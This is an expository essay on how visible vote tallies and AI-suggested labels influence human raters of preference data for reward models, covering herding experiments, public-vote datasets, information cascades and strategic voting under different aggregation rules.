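Highly rated items tend to attract more high ratings, but this could be because they are good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem by randomly giving each new comment an upvote, a downvote or no vote, so the planted votes carried no information about a comment's quality. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit.

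One planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add another. The effect accumulated, and comments with a planted upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone. *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the paper, notes that later users did not downvote the boosted comments any more than usual. The site also didn't sort comments by popularity, so an upvote didn't move a comment to a more visible place.

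Planted downvotes, by contrast, had no net effect in the long run. Some users followed them with more downvotes, but others responded with upvotes that cancelled these out. Conformity doesn't explain the upvotes. A user who upvotes a comment because its score looks unfairly low is responding to the tally, and perhaps trying to change it. A more ordinary explanation is that a user may like a comment but not bother to vote until its score turns negative, in which case the upvote is sincere and only the decision to vote has changed. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the sociologist Duncan Watts described the corrections as the work of "friends" stepping in.

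Paid raters usually have to judge every item they receive, so it matters whether planted votes changed users' judgements or only affected who voted. Users of the site could vote up, vote down or do nothing, and the researchers followed the same people over time, so they could examine both possibilities. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that planted votes led more people to vote, but the team found little sign that they attracted a particular type of voter. Planted votes did change the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, and Taylor concludes that a change of opinion was at least a significant part of the effect. "Opinion" here means the vote a person cast, and the analysis can't show whether that person privately liked the comment any better.

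Whether people follow the tally also seems to depend on the topic. The team found a clear effect for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none for economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody has explained the difference. If the effect also varies by topic in preference data, an estimate based on one kind of prompt could be badly wrong for another.

### The pull of a count beside quality and position

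Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, compared the influence of a vote count on popularity with that of two other factors. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 12 cents to look through a list of 100 science stories and recommend any that seemed important. In some versions, the button beside each story showed how many earlier participants had recommended it.

The other two influences were a story's appeal and its place in the list. To estimate them, the researchers used a group that saw no counts and a new random order for each person. Their model is:

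chance of a recommendation = chance of noticing a story at that position × chance of recommending it once noticed

They then compared the votes each story received when counts were visible with the number this model predicted. Stories in the top quarter of the range of counts received about twice as many votes, relative to the prediction, as those in the bottom quarter. The same ratio was about three for appeal and four for position. Counts therefore had a substantial effect, but a smaller one than appeal or position. Position may matter less to raters, who compare a few responses rather than scroll through 100 stories.

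Hogg and Lerman found signs that visible counts both draw attention to popular stories and change how people judge them. People were more likely to open stories with high counts. They also recommended 66% of the stories they opened when counts were visible, compared with 50% when they weren't. The increase also appeared when the same stories were compared with and without counts, so it didn't come only from people opening better stories. Averaged over stories, the recommendation rate with visible counts was 75% for stories with above-median counts and 65% for those below. Even the less popular stories had a higher rate than without counts, which suggests that the display made people more generous in general as well as steering them towards popular stories.

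Seeing the counts also made participants do less work. They spent about 40 seconds (20%) less on the task, and those who opened any stories opened an average of 2.5 instead of 4.3. This fits the suspicion that some of Eickhoff's workers read less carefully when they could see a tally.

In this case, however, less effort did not measurably harm the ranking. When the most recently recommended stories appeared first, the correlation between votes and estimated appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When everyone saw the same fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Votes did become more concentrated on a few stories when counts were shown. A developer who needed only a rough order of quality might accept that, but a reward model trained on vote shares would overestimate how strongly people preferred the leading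 stories.

Strategy is again a poor explanation. Participants could recommend as many stories as they liked, so supporting a popular one never meant giving up on a favourite. Anyone who wanted to change which stories ranked highest would have done better to skip the popular ones and vote for those close behind.

### Labels suggested by an AI

Some labelling projects now show raters a label suggested by a language model before they decide. The suggestion doesn't show how other people have voted, so raters can't use it to work out which option is likely to win. If they follow it anyway, a label on the screen can change raters' judgements even when it gives them no strategic advantage.

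Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 raters and a blind comparison group. In the main experiment, raters read 200 excerpts from New York group conversations about health and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked blind, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

| | Blind raters | Raters who saw suggestions |
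|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes also chosen by at least three of five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes also chosen by all five raters | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover suggestions shown as plain text, as text labeled as coming from an AI, and as answers already highlighted on the screen. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the conversations. The blind majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while raters who saw the suggestions as plain text applied it to 19.

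These raters took longer per excerpt than the blind group, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They failed checks of basic understanding no more often than the blind group, so they were not simply rushing. People can apparently follow a suggestion even when they are paying attention, perhaps because several themes could reasonably apply to the same excerpt and the suggested ones looked plausible.

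The change made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its themes against the human majority using F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against raters who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against raters who had. Its suggestions were the same in both cases, so the higher score came entirely from the change in the human labels.

Unlike a single suggested label, a tally also shows a rater how strongly other people agree. An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this extra information could affect raters' judgments. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked crowd workers to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, with varying help from an AI fact-checker. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw its verdict with either a confidence score or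 its reasoning did worse than people with no help. Those who saw only the verdict did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. A tally of eight votes to two resembles a verdict with a confidence score, though nobody in this experiment saw other people's votes.

Even in a later round, when the workers were better at the task, seeing the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than they were alone on examples where the fact-checker had been unsure. In the earlier round, search results and quoted evidence had helped when the fact-checker was right and done no harm when it was wrong.

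People seem to follow a source partly because they trust it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Since everyone saw the AI's suggestions, the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers, but the link with attitudes is what we would expect if trust matters.

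People may respond differently to an AI's suggestion than to a crowd's votes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed evidence from earlier research. People conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans in simple visual tasks, but informational conformity to robots was stronger when the task was very uncertain. One study suggested that people treat AI as a search tool and don't see agreement between several AI systems as a sign of reliability. The large effects of AI suggestions are therefore only a rough guide to how a human tally might affect raters.

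*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, showed raters a model's labels only after they had made their own judgements, because seeing the labels earlier could have anchored those judgements. A project could likewise hide the running tally from raters until their votes are final.

### The missing evidence on motive

None of this research measured why people followed the tally. Eickhoff recorded which label each worker chose, but the labels don't show whether a worker learned from the tally, wanted to fit in, or wanted to finish quickly. Muchnik and colleagues could tell whether people changed their votes or different people voted, but not whether voters were conforming or trying to influence the score. The case against strategic voting depends mainly on the tasks, which gave people little or nothing to gain from it.

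Someone who expects raters to vote strategically can accept all these results and still object that the tasks were poorly suited to detecting it. Workers who choose between "relevant" and "not relevant" can't make a compromise vote, so the absence of such votes isn't evidence about a rater who has four responses to choose from and cares which one wins. Dana, who preferred response C but saw votes only for A and B, would have a reason to switch to B that Eickhoff's workers never had.

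She might also feel drawn to the leader, as they were, like many of those who compromised in Fairstein and colleagues' poll game. When raters choose between two responses for a flat fee, conformity better explains a shift towards the leader. With three or more responses, either conformity or strategy could explain a vote for the leader, and only a task in which the two motives would lead to different votes can distinguish them.

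## The case that the effect is rare or harmless

Raters' motives for following a tally matter little if few raters see one or if following it does no harm. Both claims are plausible. Developers who commission preference data usually have each rater judge alone. A tally also carries information, so a rater who considers it may choose better than one who ignores it.

### Paid raters usually judge alone

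Raters can see a tally only if someone else has already rated the same item, and much preference data has only one rater per item. *ResponseRank* (2025), which tests a method for training reward models with less data, used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements on every pair of responses. For training, the researchers kept one of the four at random to imitate how developers typically collect RLHF data. If one judgement per item is typical, most raters have no earlier votes to see.

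When several people judge the same item, most projects that describe their procedure had them work separately. Wang and colleagues did so for HelpSteer3-Preference, following its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models that handle several media, three PhD students labelled each item independently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored memories, ten participants returned after three days to repeat some of their judgements and could not see even their own earlier choices.

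Hiding the tally doesn't remove every outside reason for raters to agree, because they can still share other influences. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters hired through the company Scale AI tended to give grades near −2 and +2, while those hired through another company, Translated, gave milder grades. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, though the prompts also differed.

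### Reviewers and volunteers

Some projects have a second person check the first rater's work. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) designed such a process for judging whether web pages are relevant to a search. The first rater gives a rating and copies two or three sentences from the page to support it. The second rater sees both and either confirms the rating or changes it. The reasoning is that checking an answer against a short excerpt is easier than judging the whole page from scratch.

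That was not preference data, but similar checks exist in preference projects. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide from a company that supplies raters to AI developers, mentions peer review between raters as an option, and NVIDIA used manual reviews for its first HelpSteer dataset. It is unclear how many preference projects let the reviewer see the first rater's choice.

A reviewer in this position sees one vote and evidence selected to support it. This could strongly influence their judgment, as GPT-4's suggested themes did for the raters who saw them in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. But a reviewer who can overwrite the label has no reason to vote strategically, because they get the result they want by reporting what they think.

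OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open dataset for training chatbots, is harder to classify. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies, labelled them, and ranked competing replies from best to worst. It mentions no vote counts in the ranking task, though volunteers could mark messages up or down on the site. Volunteers also earned extra leaderboard points if other people later ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to write replies others would like. The paper describes no reward for ranking replies the way others had.

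Moderators did see a tally, on a page called the Trollboard that listed volunteers by the negative labels, reports and downvotes they had collected. They used it to decide whose messages to examine, and any message they deleted stayed out of the training data. Counts of other people's votes therefore shaped this dataset by drawing moderators' attention to suspect authors, which is quite different from showing a rater the score so far.

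### Preference data from public votes

The largest exception is data taken from online forums, where readers vote on posts written by other people and can usually see the current score when they vote. A developer later treats the higher-scoring of two posts as the preferred response.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 such pairs from 18 sections of Reddit, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Stanford acknowledges in its documentation that Reddit's scores are public and that a high score attracts more positive votes, so the label may differ from the one that independent voters would have produced. Stanford also warns that models trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the score, and leaves open whether herding changes people's preferences permanently or only temporarily.

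Other collections are much bigger. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for a reward model that they hoped would capture preferences in general. Their dataset is more than 350 times the size of HelpSteer3-Preference. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, then used the model in Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline.

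Smaller public-vote datasets also remain in use. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a training mix in which about 12% of the pairs came from SHP. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on a mix that included LitBench, a set of story comparisons built from Reddit votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used SHP as training data for some experiments and scored the results with SteamSHP, a preference model that Stanford had trained partly on SHP. If visible scores distorted the votes, this evaluation would share the distortion and could not reveal it.

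These voters were readers of human-written posts, not raters in the usual sense. Most of LitBench's training stories date from 2014 to 2022, so few voters can have been trying to steer a future reward model. They may have wanted to move a post up or down the page, but, like Hogg and Lerman's participants, they could upvote as many posts as they liked. In the preference data where people most clearly saw a running tally, voters therefore had little reason to cast compromise votes, though they could easily have conformed to the tally.

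The table lists these cases and two older projects that used forum votes and come up again below. "Not stated" means the answer is unclear from the descriptions cited here.

| Data | Who judged | Could they see earlier votes? | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2- and HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 paid raters per item | No, they worked independently | No outlying grades or items with large disagreement |
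| *Omni-Reward* | 3 PhD students per item | No, they worked independently | No items with conflicting preferences |
| MultiPref | 2 experts and 2 crowd workers per item | Not stated | Majority label for evaluation |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 87 participants | Not stated; own choices hidden on repeats | No failed attention checks |
| OpenAssistant rankings | Several volunteers per item | Not stated | No spam or deleted messages |
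| Two-stage relevance judging | A second rater | Yes, one earlier rating | Not applicable |
| SHP | Reddit users | Yes | Later comment must win; each needs at least one upvote |
| LitBench | Reddit users | Yes | Later story must win; at least 10 upvotes; 25% lead |
| *A General Language Assistant* | Reddit and Stack Exchange users | Usually | Selected sections of Reddit |
| *Axiomatic Preference Modeling* | Stack Exchange users | Usually | 30% more upvotes for the winner |
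| WorldPM | Stack Exchange users | Usually | Scores must differ |

Most projects that commission ratings appear to use blind rating, but public votes can contribute more pairs. Neither count includes the data that companies keep private, and Kilcher and colleagues point out that human feedback often remains proprietary.

### What the filters catch

None of the filters in the table adjusts for the fact that voters could see the score. Some of them help anyway.

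The main rule in Stanford's SHP dataset is to include a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score, because early comments collect more votes simply by being seen by more people. If a comment starts with 1 point when another already has 40 and still finishes ahead, it does so despite less time on the page and a large visible deficit. The rule thus excludes the clearest cases of an early leader staying ahead because it was already ahead. It offers much less protection when two comments appear minutes apart and a lucky first upvote leads to more votes for one of them. SHP sets no minimum time between the two comments, but it records the gap in seconds, so a developer could add a minimum.

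*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) kept the time rule and added a margin. The winner must lead by at least 25% of its own upvotes, so the lowest qualifying score is 14 upvotes against 10. Muchnik and colleagues' planted upvotes raised scores by 25% on average. That would lift one of two equally good stories from 10 upvotes to 12 or 13, too few to qualify. But some posts snowball far more than average, and among pairs of equal quality, the ones that meet the margin are those in which this happened.

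Developers who train on the size of the lead are more exposed to the effect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) scored Stack Exchange answers by the logarithm of their upvotes, rounded to a whole number, which flattens large leads. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) used the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' votes to set the target gap between their reward scores. If showing scores doubles the leading answer's votes, the target gap grows by about 0.3, just as it would if twice as many people had independently preferred that answer.

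Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training small reward models on different versions of the data. Without the time rule, accuracy on LitBench's test set levelled off at 65%, despite 395,000 training pairs. With the time rule but no correction for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly favoured longer stories. Training with both the time rule and the length correction gave higher accuracy from only 43,827 pairs. The filters therefore matter, but the test set comes from the same kind of public votes and passed through the same filters, so a reward model that had learned which stories attract herd voting would score well on it.

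A separate check avoids that problem. Fein and colleagues had GPT models write new stories, used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt, and asked 46 crowd workers which they preferred. The workers saw no Reddit scores, and they tended to prefer the stories the model had picked as best. This gives some support to the view that visible scores do little harm, though telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is a fairly easy test.

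WorldPM's results are similarly reassuring. A model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8% of the preferences in a test drawn from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbot answers. ArmoRM, an open reward model, predicted 60.2%. Votes cast in view of a score evidently still carry a good deal of information about what other people like. But without blind votes on the same posts, nobody can tell how much more information the votes might have carried if the scores had been hidden.

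In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues also sorted pairs by the gap between the two scores and found that training on wider gaps gave no consistent advantage. Models trained on gaps of 11 or more scored higher than those trained on gaps of 1 or 2 on one benchmark (85.2 against 79.9), lower on another (71.1 against 75.2), and about the same on the Chatbot Arena test. A wider gap should mean a clearer difference in quality. Snowballing could explain the lack of a consistent advantage, since it widens gaps without adding information. So could traffic, because busy questions produce wide gaps whatever the quality of their answers.

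### When following the tally is sensible

The argument from information says that even raters who see a tally may do no harm by following it. Suppose a question has a right answer and each rater, working alone, finds it 80% of the time. That is how often Eickhoff's blind workers matched the experts. It is also consistent with the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants preferred the same response on both occasions in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person has a settled preference and reports it with probability p each time, the two reports agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. (This ignores answers of "about the same".)

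Suppose a rater sees that response A leads by two votes, both cast independently. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1. If the rater's own reading favours B, the odds fall to 4 to 1. A still has an 80% chance of being right, so a rater who wants the right answer should vote for it. With a lead of one, a reading that favours B would make the odds even, and the rater could reasonably go with their own view.

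The problem starts with the next rater, who sees a lead of three. The latest vote was a copy and added no evidence, so this rater is in the same position as the last one and copies too, as does everyone afterwards. Each rater acts sensibly, but the group learns nothing more from their votes. Economists call this an information cascade.

The first two raters are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. Otherwise they split, the tally is tied again, and the process restarts. The probability of a cascade on the wrong answer is therefore 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. A cascade starts after about three independent votes on average, however many raters follow.

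| Raters on the item | Majority wrong, blind | Majority wrong, everyone follows a lead of two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 5.9% |

This supports the view that the effect is harmless in small panels. With three raters, following the tally doesn't change the majority label, because two matching votes have already decided it. With five, it adds 1.5 percentage points of error. Commissioned datasets typically use panels of about this size. The damage appears in larger panels, where a developer who pays for 11 judgements gets only as much information as about three independent ones would provide.

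It would also be easy to miss, because a developer who checked raters one at a time would conclude that the tally was helping. In the panel of 11, the share of correct votes rises from 80% to about 90%, even as the majority becomes less reliable. Frey and van de Rijt found the same combination among people answering quiz questions.

Small panels have a different weakness, which is that agreement means less when raters follow each other. Many developers treat agreement as a sign of quality, and *Omni-Reward* lost 15% of its items at one stage to conflicting preferences. A developer might have three raters judge each item and keep only the items on which all three agree. If they rate blind, 52% of items survive and 1.5% of those are wrong. If the third rater copies the first two whenever they agree, 68% survive and 5.9% of those are wrong, because the third rater no longer catches errors the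 first two share.

The difference would be smaller with real raters than in this calculation. They don't always follow a lead of two, as the gradual slope in Eickhoff's results shows. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so 11 blind raters would rarely get their error down to 1%.

### A thousand questions with the running answer on display

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 Mechanical Turk workers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, including dog breeds, national flags, the age of celebrities and the emotion on a face. Workers earned 40 cents for each set of 20 questions, plus up to 20 cents depending on how accurate they were compared with others.

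The researchers randomly assigned each worker to answer blind or to see one of three displays. The consensus display, which is close to a running tally, listed the three most popular answers so far in order, or gave the current median if the answer was a number. The other two displays showed the three latest answers or the three answers people had been most confident in. The first three people to answer each question saw no earlier answers. On average, more than 100 people answered each question under each condition. The crowd's answer was the most popular choice, or the median for numerical questions.

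| What workers saw | Choice questions the crowd got right | Crowd's average relative error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 0.22 |
| Three latest answers | 72% | 0.17 |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 0.16 |
| Consensus so far | 67% | 0.19 |

On choice questions, which are more like picking a response, showing the consensus lowered the crowd's performance by five percentage points. Across a set of 20 choice questions, the blind crowd ranked at the 87th percentile of individual workers, and the crowd that saw the consensus ranked at the 80th.

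The results for the numerical questions are less clear. The crowd's average error was smaller when the consensus was shown, but its rank among individual answers fell from the 66th to the 63rd percentile, a statistically significant drop. A few very large misses can dominate an average error, so showing the running median may have prevented some of them while making the crowd slightly worse on ordinary questions. A defender of tallies could fairly cite the smaller error.

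Simoiu and colleagues traced the losses to poor early answers. The first three people always answered without seeing others' answers, so some questions started badly by chance. Crowds that saw the latest or the most confident answers recovered, but crowds that saw the consensus did not, even though the screen showed how few answers the consensus was based on.

Workers who saw three recent answers also learned what other people thought, and their crowds did about as well as blind ones. An early mistake drops out of view as newer answers replace it, but a cumulative count keeps it and adds the votes of everyone who copied it. Showing raters some earlier judgements may therefore be harmless in cases where showing them the running total is not.

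### Questions without a right answer

In all of these calculations and experiments, other people's votes are evidence about a fact. Many preference items also depend partly on facts, and Dana may well have been right to look again at response C when nine people had passed over it. But if the question is which of two poems a rater enjoys more, the tally is evidence only about other people's taste. A rater who follows it withholds the opinion the developer was paying for without correcting any error.

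Suppose 60% of people prefer the first poem and 40% the second, but out of habit or politeness, raters vote for whichever poem is two votes ahead. The tally will settle on the second poem in about 31% of cases. A blind panel of 11 would also favor it about 25% of the time, so a developer who keeps only the winner loses little by showing raters the tally. A developer who trains on vote shares loses much more, because whichever poem gets ahead will finish with almost every vote, and the reward model will learn near-unanimity where opinion is split 60:40.

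## Does the rating task reward a strategic vote?

Assume for now that raters care about the result. A rater then gains from a strategic vote only if it produces a result they like better than the one their sincere vote would produce. No such vote exists when raters judge a single pair and the majority decides, but one can exist when raters pick from three or more responses, or when a developer averages scores or pools many pairs to train one reward model. To find it, a rater usually has to know something about the other votes, and a running tally can provide that information.

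### One pair, decided by majority

Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B. As in Eickhoff's two-option task, voting for B can make A lose but can never help it win, so a sincere vote is at least as good whatever the tally shows. There is also no third response to block, so the compromise voting seen in the polling experiments can't arise.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the argument extends beyond majority rule. In the paper's model, an AI system faces many two-option questions, and people vote on each one separately. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preference as long as an extra vote for an option never counts against that option. Such a rule could require a two-thirds majority, use the share of votes, or pick one voter at random and follow that person's choice.

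This protection depends on keeping the questions separate. A reward model links them because it scores every response with the same parameters, so a vote on one pair can affect the outcome of another.

### Picking the best of three

Suppose nine raters have each picked the best of three responses, and the tally shows four votes for A, four for B and one for C. Dana, the tenth rater, prefers C, then B, then A. If she votes for C, A and B stay tied, and A wins the coin toss half the time. If she votes for B, B beats A by five votes to four. Because she prefers B to A, this compromise vote is better for her than a sincere vote for C.

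A compromise vote helps the last rater on an item only when her favourite cannot win and her second choice is tied with the leader or one vote behind. If Dana votes last and A leads B by five votes to three, she cannot stop A from winning. If B leads A by five to four, B wins without her help. An earlier rater has to guess at the votes still to come. If A has two votes, B has one and C has none, with six raters left, Dana's favourite, C, may still win, so she has a better reason to vote for it.

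A developer might turn each pick into two pairs rather than reduce the votes to a single winner. A vote for B would then count as B beating A and B beating C. If ten raters pick from the same three responses, and each response gets its own unconstrained score, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make the odds of one response over another equal to the ratio of their picks. For example, four picks against two gives odds of 2 to 1.

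Whether a compromise vote still helps the rater then depends on β, which sets how strongly training favours reward. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to give any of the three responses. In the ideal solution, its chance of giving a response after training is proportional to (number of picks)^β. The table shows the average value Dana gets from the trained policy if she values C at 1, B at 0.6 and A at 0.

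| β | Dana votes for C (sincere) | Dana votes for B (compromise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

At β = 1 the policy works like a lottery in which every vote is a ticket, so Dana does best by voting for her favourite. Economists call this a random dictatorship, and Wojtowicz and colleagues include it among their strategyproof rules. At higher values of β, training concentrates on the leading response, and Dana again has an incentive to vote strategically, as in an ordinary election.

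### Scores that a developer averages

Averaging creates an incentive to vote strategically even when raters judge only one response. Suppose nine raters have scored a response from 1 to 10, and the tally shows a mean of 5. Dana thinks it deserves a 4. An honest 4 brings the mean to 49/10 = 4.9. If she reports 1 instead, the mean falls to 46/10 = 4.6, which is closer to 4.

The tally shows her which way to exaggerate and by how much. If the mean were 4.2, a report of 2 would bring it almost exactly to her honest rating of 4. If the mean were 3, she would want to raise it, so a report of 1 would be a mistake. It would lower the mean to 2.8, while an honest 4 would raise it to 3.1. Without the tally, she might not know that the other raters were harsher than she is.

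A rater can benefit from voting strategically even when the contest isn't close. Every rating moves the mean, so nearly every rater who disagrees with the mean can gain a little by overstating the disagreement. People in the polling experiments voted for one candidate, so those experiments don't show whether people would do this.

A developer can remove the gain by using the median, which is the middle rating once the ratings are in order. Say the first nine are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Whether Dana adds a 4 or a 1, the two middle ratings are both 5. Any other low rating has the same effect, and a high one could only push the median further from the 4 she wants, so she may as well rate honestly.

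With an even number of raters, the usual averaging of the two middle ratings restores some of the gain from voting strategically. If the first nine ratings are 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, a rater whose honest rating is 4 gets a median of 4.5 by voting 4 and a median of 4 by voting 3. Using an odd number of raters solves this, as does always taking the lower of the two middle ratings.

The median also removes the incentive to vote strategically only for a rater who wants the score itself to be right. Developers often use scores only to rank responses, and a rater may care only about the ranking. Suppose A has ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 5, and B has 4, 4, 4 and 5. Dana thinks A deserves a 4 and B a 3. If she votes that way, both medians are 4. If she gives A a 5 instead, its median rises to 5 and A wins.

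NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer3-Preference averages the three closest grades, which partly protects against exaggeration because a lone extreme grade is usually excluded. But a rater can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose four raters have graded a pair −3, −3, +1 and +1, and Dana slightly prefers the first response, so her honest grade is −1. That is two points from both −3 and +1, so it could be averaged with either group. The label would be −2 if it were grouped with the −3s, but with the +1s the average would round to zero and the pair would be left out of training. If she reports −3 instead, the label is certain to be −3. NVIDIA's raters worked independently, so they couldn't see when exaggerating would help.

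### Many pairs in one reward model

Most preference data consist of pairs, which look safe from strategic voting individually but not when pooled. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on many people's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the others. If raters compare every pair equally often, this is the same as ranking responses by total wins.

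To see why, suppose ten raters each compare A, B and C in all three possible pairs. Training stops when no small change to a score would reduce the penalty. For A's score, that point comes when the number of wins the model predicts for A equals the number A really won:

10 × P(A preferred to B) + 10 × P(A preferred to C) = A's wins

Matching equations hold for B and C. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its predicted total of wins is also higher. Since the predicted totals match the real ones, the scores rank the responses by wins. Halpern and colleagues give a short general proof that uses the same equation.

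The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models compute all their scores with one network, so the theorem's result can fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. Even when every rater prefers one response to another, such a model can score the other higher, because it has to fit all the other comparisons with the same weights. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to the incentives but won't predict every score.

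Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have the same incentive. Suppose nine raters have compared all three pairs of A, B and C, and the tenth rater, Dana, prefers A to B and B to C.

| | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine raters | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Dana answers sincerely | 12 | 12 | 6 |
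| Dana falsely prefers C to B | 12 | 11 | 7 |

Her sincere answers leave A and B tied. She makes A the winner by giving one false answer, on a pair that doesn't include A. A's fitted score is then about 0.14 higher than B's. With β = 5, that gap doubles the policy's odds of producing A rather than B.

Unlike in a compromise vote, Dana still supports her favourite here, but she lowers its closest rival, B, by ranking it below C, which she thinks is worse. This false label could do damage elsewhere, because the reward model learns that whatever distinguishes C from B is good.

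If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the voting rule changes to what Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. This rule ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. Dana's false answer would then matter only if it changed the majority between B and C, so she would have far fewer chances to gain from it.

A result from Wojtowicz and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They show that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters answer without random error and the trained model faces the same mix of questions as the raters did. The results differ because they assume the trained model receives two options and chooses between them at random, with the probabilities that the scores imply. In the example, such a model picks each response in proportion to its wins. Dana's false answer leaves A on 12 out of 30, moves B from 12 to 11 and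 C from 6 to 7, so it only replaces a little of her second choice with her last choice.

A chatbot, by contrast, writes its own responses, and training pushes it towards those with high scores. The order of the scores then matters more than the exact number of wins, so Dana benefits if B loses first place. As with picks from three responses, her incentive depends on how far training goes beyond reproducing the raters' votes. The assumption about random error matters too. If an honest rater with a mild preference would choose A only 60% of the time, choosing A every time exaggerates that preference and moves the pooled result.

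### What a manipulator needs to know

Dana's false answer worked because she knew the totals. Suppose the totals after nine raters had been 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. Sincere answers from her would have produced a three-way tie at 10. The same false answer would have made C, the response she likes least, win with 11, against 10 for A and 9 for B. A rater who can't see the totals doesn't know whether a false answer will help or backfire.

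Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied how much a voter has to know about the other votes to manipulate safely. They looked for false votes that, given what the voter knows, could never turn out worse than the sincere vote and would sometimes turn out better. A voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no such false vote under the Borda count. The same is true under plurality if there are enough other voters (at least six when there are three options).

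Under most rules, knowing only who is currently winning doesn't help either, but knowing the current scores does help under most rules that award points by rank. In their example, a voter whose favourite is too far behind to win switches to a candidate who can. A display that named the leading response but hid the counts would therefore not tell a cautious strategic rater enough to switch safely, though it might influence a conforming rater just as much. Raters willing to take a chance could still act on a guess, as Forsythe's students did when they voted after a poll.

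To vote strategically, a rater also needs to see the right tallies. Dana needed the win totals for all three responses to find her false answer. The count for B against C alone would not have shown her how close A was to winning. Most preference projects present one pair at a time, so even a project that displayed tallies might not show the totals needed for this kind of manipulation.

With three or four responses, a rater could check every possible ballot by hand, so hiding the votes protects the result mainly by leaving her unsure which ballot would help. Some researchers have hoped that strategic votes would be too hard to calculate, but the supporting results are about elections with many options. Conitzer and colleagues show that hiding as few as four pairwise preferences in each vote makes the Borda calculation NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. *Complexity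 of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) extends this kind of result to several other rules.

*Lie on the Fly* (2019) studies a setting closer to rating, in which an organiser asks voters for their preferences a few candidates at a time. Its algorithm finds a false answer that helps the voter whenever one exists. A careful organiser can avoid most questions that invite false answers, but then needs more questions to find a winner. The paper also cites earlier evidence that incomplete ballots create more chances to manipulate a Borda count and make those chances easier to find. Few raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt, so most ballots in preference datasets are incomplete.

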